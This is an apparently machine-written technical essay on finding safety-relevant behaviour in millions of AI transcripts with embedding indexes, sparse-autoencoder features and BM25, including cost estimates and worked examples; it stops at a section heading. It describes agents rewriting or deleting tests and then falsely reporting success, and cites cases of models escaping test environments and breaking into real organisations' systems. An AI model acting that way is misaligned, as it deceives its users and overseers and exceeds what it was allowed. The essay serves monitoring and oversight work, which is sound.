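# Searching large logs of model outputs for safety-relevant behaviour with approximate indexes

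## What it takes to search millions of transcripts

Developers and evaluators of AI models keep records of what the models write and do, and sometimes need to find the few that show a particular kind of conduct, such as deception, cheating on a test or an unauthorised action. The collections can run to millions of records, far too many for people to read and often too many for another AI model to read at a reasonable price. An approximate index is a data structure that narrows such a collection to a short list of likely candidates without comparing the query with every record. It makes the search fast and cheap but may miss some relevant records.

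### What a log contains and who searches it

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any records that an AI system generates in use. These include prompts and instructions, the system's replies, reasoning and tool calls, the results the tools return, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. A transcript is the stored record of one session, which may be a short chat or the work of an agent (a model that runs in a loop and calls tools such as a web browser or a command line until it finishes a task). Transcripts vary enormously in length. Dubois and colleagues allowed their agents up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a cybersecurity challenge. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

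Developers search their own logs, sometimes long after the runs took place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs for cases in which its model Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

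Government institutes search for somewhat different things. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the open-source tool the institute uses to look for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being evaluated, and calls to tools that do not exist. Refusals matter to testers because a model that refuses a task can look unable to do it. In Dubois and colleagues' worked example, agents had scored unexpectedly low on hacking tasks, and some transcripts showed agents declining key steps as too dangerous. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can infer from a benchmark score alone that an agent is safe to deploy, because the score records what the agent achieved and only the log records how.

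Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, also do this work. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages that agents had sent one another. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, including those used for experiments. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

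### Passages, embeddings and inverted indexes

A behaviour may occupy a few lines of a long transcript, so transcripts are usually split into passages and each passage is indexed separately. The simplest way to look up passages is by their words. An inverted index lists, for each word, the passages that contain it, much as a book's index lists page numbers. Each word's list is called a posting list. A search for "sorry" reads only that word's posting list, not the rest of the collection.

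Keyword search fails when the behaviour has no fixed vocabulary. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". These terms caught a few, but the researchers then found by reading that models refuse in many other ways, some without any obvious keyword.

Embeddings let a search find passages that don't share the query's exact words. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network called an encoder computes for a passage. Passages that the encoder treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. The investigator's query also gets an embedding, and the search looks for the passages nearest to it. An exact search computes the distance from the query to every passage. An inverted index for embeddings avoids this by dividing the space into regions, called cells, and keeping a posting list of the passages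 in each cell. The search then checks only the few cells closest to the query. The index is approximate because the search misses passages that lie near the query but in an unopened cell.

### Index recall and behaviour recall

Engineers measure that loss as index recall, the share of a query's true nearest neighbours that the index returns. Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, a paper written with Nikos Mamoulis, gives the standard formula. If N is the set of the k passages truly nearest to the query and A is the set of k passages that the index returned, then

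Recall@k = |A ∩ N| / k.

An index that returns 9 of the 10 passages nearest to a query has a recall of 0.9, whether or not those passages show deception or cheating. An investigator cares about what share of the transcripts showing the behaviour the whole search finds. This share, the behaviour recall, can be zero even when index recall is perfect.

Suppose a log holds six passages, each from a different transcript, and an investigator wants to find the cases where a coding agent tampered with its tests. She searches for "the agent faked the test results" and asks for the three nearest passages. The distances below are invented.

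| Passage | Distance from the query | Tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks whether a colleague faked some test results | 0.31 | no |
| The agent apologises for misreading a test result | 0.35 | no |
| The agent explains how auditors detect faked results | 0.38 | no |
| The agent repairs a bug and reports that all tests pass | 0.82 | no |
| The agent rewrites a failing test so that it always passes | 0.85 | yes |
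| The agent deletes a check and reports success | 0.88 | yes |

The index returns the first three rows, which are the true nearest neighbours, so index recall is 3/3. Behaviour recall is 0/2. The tampering passages consist of file edits and a report of success, and this encoder places them close to legitimate repair work and far from passages about faking. A more accurate index would return the same three rows. Asking for six results would include both cases, but in a real log a great many harmless passages may be closer to the query than the tampering ones. The investigator needs a different query or a different encoder.

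*The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), which documents Meta's widely used vector search software, divides the work between encoder and index in what it calls an "embedding contract". The encoder has to produce distances that agree with the task, and the index has to reproduce the results of exact search as faithfully as it can. Index recall measures only how well the index does this, not whether the encoder's distances suit the task.

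Even an exact search can miss the right item, because the encoder may place other items closer to the query. *VecDBLens* (Zhou, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures, comparing each of 20,000 captions with all 1,259,732 images in a news collection. In the paper's worst case, which used the weakest of three encoders, the nearest image was the one belonging to the caption in 408 cases, or 2.04%. The right image was among the ten nearest for 7% of captions with that encoder and 27% with the best one. These rates should not be applied to transcripts, because a news caption may fit several photographs equally well, and matching text with pictures is a different problem from matching text with text. The effect of size probably does carry over, since a larger pool holds more items that happen to lie closer than the right one. On another collection, the best encoder's top-ten rate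 fell from 97% to 76% when the pool was enlarged from a test subset to the full set of images, still with exact search.

Index recall can also fall with little effect on the share of results that are relevant. Dimitropoulos found, on four sets of images sorted into classes, that the share of returned neighbours belonging to the right class barely changed as index recall fell from 1 to 0.4. The substitutes were nearly as close as the neighbours they replaced. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis conclude that engineers put too many resources into achieving high index recall. This conclusion is less certain for rare behaviours. Each image class has thousands of members, and any of them counts as a correct result. When only a handful of transcripts show a behaviour, there are few substitutes, and a neighbour that the index misses may be one of that handful.

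### A log of ten million transcripts

A log of 10 million transcripts, each 5,000 tokens long, can be split into 50 million passages of 1,000 tokens. If one transcript in 100,000 shows the flagged behaviour (a prevalence of 0.001%), the log contains 100 such transcripts. If the behaviour appears in only one passage of each, the search has to find 100 passages among 50 million, or one in 500,000.

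Rates of this order are realistic. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000. Many of those alerts came from staff who were deliberately provoking the model, so the natural rate was lower. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but those evaluations had instructed the model to attack something, and the review may have missed other runs.

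Precision is the share of returned transcripts that show the behaviour. Random sampling has, on average, a precision equal to the behaviour's prevalence. If one transcript in 100,000 shows the behaviour, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing a case, and it takes a sample of roughly 300,000 to have a 95% chance. A search that returns the entire log has a behaviour recall of 100%, but its precision is 0.001% and it leaves reviewers to read every transcript.

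### The cost of reading everything

A language model could act as a judge, reading each transcript against a written definition of the behaviour and deciding whether the behaviour is present. Ten million transcripts of 5,000 tokens each contain 50 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens, reading them would cost $100,000, or one cent per transcript. The total is proportional to the token price, which differs between models and changes often, so anyone who reuses this estimate should use the current price. The estimate leaves out the judge's written verdicts and the definition itself, which the judge has to read again with every transcript. A 500-token definition would add $10,000.

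Five thousand tokens is also short for an agent transcript. If every transcript ran to the 2.5 million tokens that Dubois and colleagues allowed, each would cost $5 to read and the whole log would cost $50 million.

Running a judge over the full log would also take up people's time. If the judge wrongly flagged one clean transcript in a thousand, reviewers would have to sort through about 10,000 false alarms to find at most 100 real cases.

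Still, a large developer with one standing question could afford $100,000, and OpenAI's monitoring of tens of millions of sessions suggests that at least one company will pay for broad coverage. The reasons to build an index are to run many different searches and to get results quickly.

An index saves more money when it is reused for many questions. Suppose it passes 10,000 candidate transcripts to the judge for each question, at a cost of $100, and make the pessimistic assumption that building it costs as much as reading the whole log, $100,000. The first question then costs $100,100, slightly more than reading everything. After two questions the totals are $100,200 with the index and $200,000 without it, and after ten they are $101,000 and $1 million. An encoder is usually much smaller than a judge, so building the index should cost well below $100,000, and it may pay for itself on the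 first question. Douze and colleagues make the same point about time, noting that the time taken to build a fixed index no longer matters when a great many searches use it.

If investigators can write down their questions in advance, they can give the judge all ten definitions at once and have it read the log a single time. But Anthropic's question about internet access arose from another company's disclosure, after the runs. Investigators also revise their definitions once they see the first results, and each revision would require another pass through the log.

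One pass over the 50 billion tokens would take about three and a half days with a provider that accepts 10 million tokens a minute. That is too long when an intrusion may still be under way. METR notes that OpenAI gave its investigators unusually high rate limits so that they could get through a far smaller set of transcripts quickly.

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, faced this choice with 252,557 sessions from deployed agents. They judged it too costly to have a model or a person review every session, so a program scans the records for candidates and a cheap model confirms or rejects each one. This produced more confirmed cases than having a model read the sessions directly, for the same number of tokens. Their program looks for tool errors, sequences of events and keywords and does not use embeddings, but the economics are the same. They are also the same in live monitoring,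 for which *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) recommends a similar tiering of effort. Min and colleagues had an easier goal in one respect, because they were collecting test cases, by default no more than 50 for each behaviour, and could stop when they had enough, whereas an investigator who wants to know how often a model deceives its users has to keep searching.

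For a small log, an index may not be worth building. Reading 141,006 runs of 5,000 tokens each in full would cost about $1,400.

### The order of work

The first step in an indexed search is to split the transcripts into passages, convert them into a form a machine can compare, and write the behaviour as a query in the same form. The next step is to build the index and use the query to retrieve candidates from it. The candidates are then ranked from most to least likely, because the judge will read only as many as the budget allows. The judge confirms or rejects the ones it reads, and people check its verdicts.

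The last step is to estimate how many relevant transcripts the search missed. In the costing above, the judge reads 10,000 transcripts and leaves 99.9% of the log unread. Dubois and colleagues advise reviewing a sample of what a search did not flag, which works well for common behaviours such as refusals but is much harder for rare ones. If the search has found 50 of 100 relevant transcripts, the other 50 are among nearly 10 million, and a random sample of 1,000 has about one chance in 200 of containing any of them.

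## Representing transcripts and stating what to look for

Zhou and colleagues treat the results of exact search as the upper limit for every index that uses the same embeddings. That limit depends on how the investigator splits the transcripts and describes the target behaviour before indexing.

### Passage length and overlap

Short passages keep small events visible. Many encoders compute a passage's embedding by averaging over its tokens, so a few unusual lines in a long passage barely change the result. As a simplification, suppose that text showing test tampering points in one direction, that ordinary coding text points at right angles to it, and that the embedding is the average of the two, weighted by length. If a share p of the tokens shows tampering, the cosine similarity between the passage and a perfect query for tampering is

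p / √(p² + (1 − p)²).

In a simple model, a passage's embedding is the average of its token vectors, which all have the same length. Tokens about tampering point in the same direction as the query, and all other tokens share a direction perpendicular to it. The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With 100 tokens of tampering, the similarity between the query and the passage is 0.71 for a passage of 200 tokens, 0.11 for one of 1,000, and 0.02 for a whole transcript of 5,000. Real encoders don't treat tokens separately and may keep more of the event, but longer passages still dilute it.

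Shorter passages take more storage and more compute to search. The log of 10 million transcripts splits into 50 million passages of 1,000 tokens, or 250 million passages of 200 tokens. Shorter passages also separate more actions from the text that explains them.

Cutting transcripts at fixed intervals splits some events across passages. If a 5,000-token transcript is cut every 1,000 tokens, a 150-token event is split about one time in eight. If the passages overlap, with each repeating the last 200 tokens of the one before it, every event of up to 200 tokens appears whole in at least one passage. Each transcript then makes six passages instead of five, so the index grows by a fifth. Cutting between turns and keeping each tool call with its result avoids many splits without enlarging the index. The calculations below assume 50 million passages without overlap.

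### Speakers, metadata and duplicates

The search for "the agent faked the test results" ranked a user's question about a colleague above every case of tampering. If the index records who wrote each passage, the investigator can exclude that question by searching only the agent's text. Reasoning needs a separate label, because a model may consider cheating and decide against it, or may plan something it doesn't mention in its reply. Tool calls consist largely of commands and code, which an encoder trained on prose may represent badly.

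Similarity scores may also mean different things in different kinds of text. *MATCH* (2026) describes a system that tags scientific articles with concepts. The system handles this difference by searching titles, abstracts and keywords separately. A keyword must be nearly identical to a concept's name, but sentences in an abstract can match a concept's explanation more loosely. An investigator could likewise set one cut-off for tool calls and another for replies.

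Separating the speakers removes context that the judge will need. To decide whether an action was unauthorised, the judge must know what the user allowed, which the user may have stated thirty turns earlier. Each passage should be stored with its transcript's identifier and its position in the transcript so that the judge can read the surrounding text. Other useful metadata include the model version, the date, the task and the name of each tool. Metadata alone can answer some questions. For example, a program can find calls to nonexistent tools by comparing the tool names the agent used with the list it received.

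Duplicates are common in agent logs because agent software often resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. A log that stores each request separately would hold the first turn of a 20-turn session 20 times, and 210 turns in total. Standard instructions and repeated runs of the same task add more copies. If one of these texts is close to the query, its copies can fill the list of 10,000 candidates. It is better to index each text once and attach a list of the transcripts that contain it. This list also preserves the counts needed to work out prevalence, which would be lost by just deleting the copies.

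### Behaviour spread over many turns

Some behaviour is visible only when a reader puts several passages together. Consider one invented transcript, cut into five.

| Passage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a bug fix and says not to change the tests |
| 2 | The agent runs the tests and three fail |
| 3 | The agent edits a file called checks.py |
| 4 | The agent runs the tests again and all pass |
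| 5 | The agent reports that it fixed the bug and left the tests alone |

If checks.py contains the tests, the agent disobeyed the user and then lied about it. But each passage on its own could equally come from an honest repair, so there is no reason to expect a query about lying to be closer to these five than to millions of others. If 30 of the example log's 100 relevant transcripts were of this kind, we would expect a search that scores passages one at a time to find at most about 70, however accurate the index.

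A single embedding for the whole transcript covers all five events but dilutes each one. Alternatively, passages can be scored separately and their scores combined by transcript. Taking the highest score favours a transcript with one striking passage, while adding the scores favours one with many weak signs. A transcript with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 ranks above one with five scores of 0.5 by maximum, but below it by sum (1.3 to 2.5). *MATCH* uses both the strongest match and repeated matches. *Latent Terms* (2026), which combines signals from the individual tokens of a text, reports that sums did slightly but consistently better than maxima. It attributes this to maxima discarding weaker evidence that recurs. Sums need a correction for length, because the 2,500 passages in a 2.5-million-token agent transcript add up to 250 even if each scores a meaningless 0.1.

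Combining scores helps when the same sign recurs, but not with the lie in the table, which is a contradiction between passages that look nothing alike. To find that, an investigator can search separately for failing tests, edits to test files and claims to have left the tests alone, then keep the transcripts that contain all three in that order. This only works for patterns she has thought of beforehand. She could instead have a language model summarise each transcript and add the summaries to the index, but the model would then have to read the whole log.

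### Text about a behaviour and text that shows it

Even when one passage contains the whole behaviour, a search with an ordinary encoder tends to rank it below passages that discuss the behaviour. Developers usually train encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. These pairs share a subject, so the encoder learns to put texts on the same subject close together. A search for faked test results therefore tends to rank an article about faking above a transcript in which an agent fakes a result while repairing a payment system, because the transcript is mostly about payments.

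In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched chat responses for cases in which a model was stuck in a loop and repeated itself. The top result from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large was a passage that explained that a model's "context memory is getting corrupted or reset incorrectly" but did not repeat itself. Their own method ranked a French text that says "de la peur" over and over first, and a recipe that lists the same diced tomato several times second.

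*Description-Based Text Similarity* (2023) studies the same problem for descriptions in general. A description is more abstract than the text it describes and shares few words with it. Common encoders represent this relation poorly, even though large language models can recognise it. The paper trains one encoder for descriptions and another for texts on matching pairs, so that each description lies close to its text. This training needs many examples, and a behaviour that occurs in one transcript in 100,000 provides few. An investigator who can't train an encoder has four other options.

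### Four ways to improve the match

An investigator who already has a confirmed case of the behaviour can use it as the query. *A Computational Framework to Identify Self-Aspects in Text* (2025), which assesses methods for detecting how people write about themselves, describes embedding search as especially useful when a well-curated set of annotated examples exists. However, the search also matches the example's subject, so a case of tampering in payment software will also retrieve honest payment code. Using several cases from unrelated tasks reduces this problem, since the behaviour may be all they have in common. Searching with examples is also poor at finding forms of the behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

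If the investigator has no confirmed example of a behaviour, a language model can invent some. In query expansion, the investigator describes the behaviour and the model writes short phrases that might appear in a text showing it. The search runs once for each phrase and merges the results. This adds little work because the index doesn't change. However, the search can match the details of the invented phrases instead of the behaviour. For the query about text that repeats in a loop, the model wrote phrases such as "The sky is blue. The sky is blue", and the top result was "Grass is green.", which has a similar subject but no repetition.

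The third method changes the passages instead of the query. A language model describes each passage in a few words, such as "agent edits a test after it fails", and the encoder embeds the descriptions. A query about behaviour is then compared with text that also describes behaviour, which is the kind of comparison encoders handle best. In one version, LLM-driven feature discovery, the model lists 10 to 20 notable features for each user turn, piece of reasoning or reply. An encoder embeds the features, a program clusters them by similarity, and a model names each cluster. Investigators can read the names and notice behaviours they had not thought to search for.

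Having a model describe every passage costs $100,000 for reading the log, the same as for the judge, plus $50,000 for writing if each description takes 100 tokens and output costs $10 per million. A cheaper model would reduce both figures. The descriptions can serve many later questions, but a description only helps if it mentions the relevant detail, and the model writes it before anyone has asked the question. A model that is given one passage at a time will also miss the contradiction in the five-passage transcript.

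The fourth method takes its descriptions from inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a very long list. If x is the list of numbers inside the model at one token, the autoencoder computes

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

Here a holds the feature strengths, σ is a simple non-linear function, and training adjusts the weights W and b so that x̂ comes close to x. Because a is much longer than x and training penalises solutions in which many features are active at once, each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. To label a feature, a language model compares ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't and describes what the first ten share.

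Because only a few features are active in any text, an inverted index can treat them as words. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) does this with features learned from the embeddings of an ordinary search encoder. This takes little compute, but the features can only represent information that the embedding retains. Jiang and colleagues took their features from a large language model that processes the text token by token.

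### The test by Jiang and colleagues

Jiang and colleagues released their paper in December 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the reader model. The reader can be different from the model that wrote the transcripts because it is only used to read them. A sparse autoencoder from Goodfire, trained on a million chat conversations, turned the state of the reader's 50th layer into 65,536 features, of which 61,521 had labels. For each feature, the researchers kept the highest activation anywhere in the text, a step called max-pooling. Each text became one list of 65,536 numbers, most of them zero.

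A search starts from a written description of the property of interest. An encoder finds the features whose labels are most similar to the description, and a language model can then discard irrelevant ones and rank the rest. Each text's score is a weighted sum of its activations on the chosen features. A temperature setting controls how much weight goes to features other than the best match.

The researchers tested this on six collections of 10,000 texts each: chat prompts, chat responses, reasoning traces from the model DeepSeek-R1, general documents, biology abstracts and short stories. They wrote 30 to 50 property queries for each collection, and a language model decided which texts had each property. The comparison methods included encoders from OpenAI and Google, with and without query expansion, and the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B with an instruction to look for texts that have the property.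 Another was BM25, a standard word-matching score, with keywords from a language model.

The main measure was mean average precision. Average precision for one query is the mean of the ranking's precision at the position of each relevant text. If the only two relevant texts rank first and fourth, it is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. The score is the mean of average precision over all queries. These are the results for the strongest comparison method, the autoencoder features, and a combination of the two rankings.

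| Collection | OpenAI encoder with query expansion | Autoencoder features | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chat responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| General documents | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The features did clearly better on responses, reasoning traces and stories, clearly worse on prompts, and about the same on the other two collections. Combining the rankings gave the best score on every collection except reasoning traces, which suggests that the two methods usually find different texts. The researchers chose the number of phrases and the temperature by their average score on these collections, so all the scores are probably a little high. The scores also measure agreement with a language model's labels, which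 can be wrong.

The averages combine very different results for individual queries. On the loop query, average precision rose from 0.129 with the expanded OpenAI search to 0.532 with the features. On prompts that mix languages, it rose from 0.235 to 0.810. But it fell from 0.436 to 0.063 for sexually explicit documents and from 0.462 to 0.176 for angry or hostile ones. Goodfire removed many harmful features before releasing the autoencoder, which may explain part of these drops. If so, the removal makes the autoencoder less useful for safety work, and an investigator should check that the features she needs still exist.

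Searching with features can also return text that describes a behaviour instead of text that shows it. For the query about brief responses, the best-matching feature was labelled "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses", and average precision fell from 0.657 to 0.434. This feature responds to requests for brevity, so it is a poor guide to whether the answer was brief.

Jiang and colleagues name several limits. What an autoencoder can find depends on its training data. It takes more compute to run than an ordinary encoder, and it isn't trained to measure similarity. It also suffers from feature absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one in some cases where the broader one applies. For example, a general feature for deception might not activate on a false report about tests because a more specific feature activated instead. The software accepted at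 most 2,048 tokens at a time, which is enough for a passage but far too few for most agent transcripts.

A 70-billion-parameter reader is almost nine times the size of the Qwen encoder, and passing 50 billion tokens through it could cost about as much as using a cheap judge. Smaller readers may be good enough. In further tests with Google's Gemma models, larger readers and more features both improved search, but the number of features had the larger effect.

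These scores are hard to extrapolate to a real log, because the example log's 50 million passages are 5,000 times as many as the 10,000 texts tested. Suppose a feature responds to every relevant passage and also, wrongly, to one irrelevant passage in 1,000. It would produce about 10 false hits in a collection of 10,000, but about 50,000 in the full log, where there are only 100 true ones, so its precision would be about 0.2%. At the example log's prevalence, a collection of 10,000 passages would most likely contain no relevant ones, so a test of this size can't measure how well a method finds something so rare.

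### What one vector per passage can represent

Three of the four methods still represent each passage, or its description, by a single embedding of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that such embeddings cannot return every possible set of results. In a two-dimensional example, four passages lie at the north, east, south and west of a circle, and each query is a direction that returns the two nearest passages. Some query returns north and east, but none returns north and south, because east or west is always nearer than one of them. Wherever the passages are placed on the circle, the two nearest are always neighbours, so queries can return at most four of the six possible pairs.

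More dimensions allow more sets. In the theorem, n passages and all queries are vectors of length 1 with d numbers each, and a query scores a passage by the cosine between them. A query returns a set of k passages with margin γ if every passage in the set scores at least 2γ higher than every passage outside it. If such a query exists for every possible set of k passages, then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

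where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from n. The proof counts how many queries fit into the space. Any two sets differ in at least one passage each way, and the order of those two passages has to reverse between the two queries, which forces the queries to lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. The ratio of the volumes limits their number to (1 + 1/γ)^d.

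For 50 million passages and a margin of 0.1, being able to return every possible set of 10 passages requires at least 68 numbers per embedding. For sets of 100, that margin is impossible in any dimension. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest achievable margin for sets of k passages is about 1/(2√k), which is 0.05 when k is 100. At that margin, the formula requires at least 463 numbers per embedding. Many encoders produce between 768 and 4,096, so the theorem alone does not rule them out, but it gives only a minimum, and exceeding it may not be enough.

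Bangachev and colleagues also show that the dimension needed for the largest margin grows in proportion to k log(n/k). For sets of 100, a thousand times as many passages would need embeddings only about 50% longer. If no margin is required, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of passages, but the scores are then so close together that even slight rounding would spoil the result.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short texts, each listing what an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes X?", each with two correct answers. The answers come from a group of 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every pair among them. The table gives the percentage of the correct texts that appear in the first 2, 10 and 100 results.

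| Method | Numbers per embedding | First 2 | First 10 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini Embed | 3,072 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 Embed | 4,096 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 23.1 | 34.6 | 54.8 |
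| BM25 | none (matches words) | 85.7 | 90.4 | 93.6 |

Word matching scores much higher because the query and the answer use the same word. In a version with only the 46 relevant texts, replacing the liked things with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 texts and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly.

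The LIMIT scores are poor evidence for the theorem, because embedding length can't be the cause of the low scores on the 46-text version. Weller and colleagues found that embeddings of only 12 numbers can represent that version when a program adjusts them directly to fit the answers. The best encoder used embeddings of 4,096 numbers and still put only 54.3% of the correct texts in its first two results.

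Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, attribute retrieval failures to how queries are encoded. On 20 datasets, they left the document embeddings fixed and used the correct answers to compute the best query vector they could for each question. These vectors found over 95% of the correct documents on nearly every dataset. Real query encoders rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%. Training the encoders on some of the queries gave near-perfect results on those queries but little improvement on the others. On BRIGHT, a benchmark in which questions share few words with their answers, the larger encoder found 98% of the correct documents for training queries and 25% for new ones.

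The 95% figure shows that a good query vector usually exists, but leaves open whether the embeddings represent the property being searched for, or whether anyone could find that vector without already knowing the answers. Random vectors with 768 numbers would also allow near-perfect retrieval of any handful of documents, because the sum of those few vectors lies closer to each of them than to almost any other vector. The one clear exception in the study fits this explanation, since its queries have a median of 529 correct documents each.

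The theorem is of very little use for predicting how well safety searches will work. It concerns the ability to return every possible set of passages, but an investigator wants only a few particular sets. Weller and colleagues say they cannot predict which sets will fail and have no result for searches that tolerate mistakes. An investigator tolerates many mistakes, since she passes 10,000 candidates to the judge hoping to catch 100. LIMIT contains no transcripts or behaviours, so its scores do not predict how often an encoder would miss deception or cheating.

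The results are more of a concern for queries that join several conditions, such as "the agent changed the tests, the user had forbidden it, and the final report denied it". Each added condition makes the set of matching transcripts more arbitrary, and one query vector has to represent all the conditions. Searching for each condition separately and comparing the lists of transcripts avoids having to represent them all in one vector.

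## Word-based inverted indexes and ranking

A search using an inverted index of words looks up each part of the query separately and then compares the lists of matching passages. It needs no encoder, and an investigator can see exactly which words made a passage match.

### Four outputs in an index

Suppose a log contains only these four invented outputs from coding sessions, each short enough to be one passage.

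1. Test failed so I deleted the test
2. I fixed the bug and the test passed
3. bash: pytest: command not found
4. I deleted the old log and then ran the slow test again

A program puts the text in lower case, removes the punctuation, splits the text into words and numbers the words in order. It then writes a posting list for every word. Each entry gives the number of the output, the term frequency (how often the word occurs there) and the word's positions. Some of the lists look like this:

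| Word | Posting list: output, term frequency, [positions] |
|---|---|
| deleted | (1, 1, [5]), (4, 1, [2]) |
| test | (1, 2, [1, 7]), (2, 1, [7]), (4, 1, [11]) |
| the | (1, 1, [6]), (2, 2, [3, 6]), (4, 2, [3, 9]) |
| command | (3, 1, [3]) |

To answer the query "deleted AND test", the engine reads both lists in parallel. Both start with output 1, which is a match. The next entry for "deleted" is output 4, so the engine jumps ahead in the list for "test" to the first entry that is 4 or higher, skipping output 2 and finding a second match at output 4. *Join Indices for Search Engines* (2026) describes such jumps as a standard optimisation. Jumping saves the most work when one word is rare. If one word occurs in 500 passages and the other in 5 million, the engine needs about 500 jumps and skips most of the longer list.

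The phrase query "deleted the test" also uses the positions. The engine first finds the outputs that contain all three words, which are again 1 and 4, and checks positions only in those. In output 1 the words are at positions 5, 6 and 7, so the phrase matches. In output 4 "deleted the" is at positions 2 and 3 but "test" is at 11, so the phrase doesn't match. Here the phrase query separates the agent that deleted a test from the one that deleted a log, but it would also miss an output containing "deleted the failing test".

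### Inverse document frequency and BM25

An AND query for two common words could match millions of the 50 million passages in the example log, so the engine has to rank the matches.

A rare word says more about a passage than a common one. Inverse document frequency (idf) turns this into a weight. Apache Lucene's *Class BM25Similarity*, the documentation of a widely used open-source search library, gives the formula

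idf(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)),

where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word t. In the four outputs, "deleted" occurs in two and gets a weight of ln 2 = 0.69, while "test" occurs in three and gets 0.36. An older version of the formula leaves out the "1 +". As Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25* points out, that version turns negative for any word found in more than half the collection. "Test" would then have a weight of −0.85, and containing it would count against an output. In the example log, a word found in 500 of the 50 million passages has a weight of 11.5, about 17 times the weight of a word found in half of them. The same weighting works for any countable symbol, including the nodes of a vocabulary tree.

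BM25 combines idf with term frequency and length. The score of a passage d for a query q is

score(q, d) = Σ idf(t) · f / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L / L_avg)),

where the sum runs over the query's words, f is the frequency of the word in the passage, L is the passage's length in words and L_avg is the average length. Apache Lucene sets k₁ to 1.2 and b to 0.75 by default. Theory doesn't fix these numbers, and Stanford NLP recommends tuning them on a separate test collection. Some versions multiply every score by k₁ + 1, which leaves the order unchanged.

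The fraction in the formula makes each repetition of a word add less to the score, an effect that search researchers call saturation. In a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word adds 45% of the word's idf to the score, while two add a total of 63%, ten add 89% and a hundred add 99%. A passage in which a looping agent prints "test" a hundred times therefore scores only about twice as high on that word as a passage that contains it once.

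The length term corrects for the higher word counts of long texts. The correction is deliberately partial, because a text's word counts should be discounted if it is long from wordiness, but not if it is long because it covers more material. The parameter b sets the strength of the correction, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

The length term hardly matters when every passage has 1,000 tokens, but it can badly distort the ranking of whole transcripts. In a log whose transcripts average 5,000 tokens, a transcript of 2.5 million tokens has a length ratio of 500. A single occurrence of a telltale command then adds only 0.2% of the command's idf to the transcript's score, compared with 45% in a transcript of average length. Ranking whole agent transcripts with the default settings would therefore place the longest ones far down the results, so it is safer to rank passages or to lower b.

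For the query "deleted test", outputs 1 and 4 score as follows. The average length of the four outputs is 8 words.

| | Output 1 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 7 | 12 |
| k₁ · (1 − b + b · L / L_avg) | 1.09 | 1.65 |
| Contribution of "deleted" | 0.693 × 1/2.09 = 0.332 | 0.693 × 1/2.65 = 0.262 |
| Contribution of "test" | 0.357 × 2/3.09 = 0.231 | 0.357 × 1/2.65 = 0.135 |
| Score (added before rounding) | 0.563 | 0.396 |

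Output 1, the tampering case, ranks first partly by luck. BM25 ignores word order, and this output scores highest because it is shorter and contains "test" twice. An equally short output about deleting a test log would have scored just as well.

### Skipping passages without losing results

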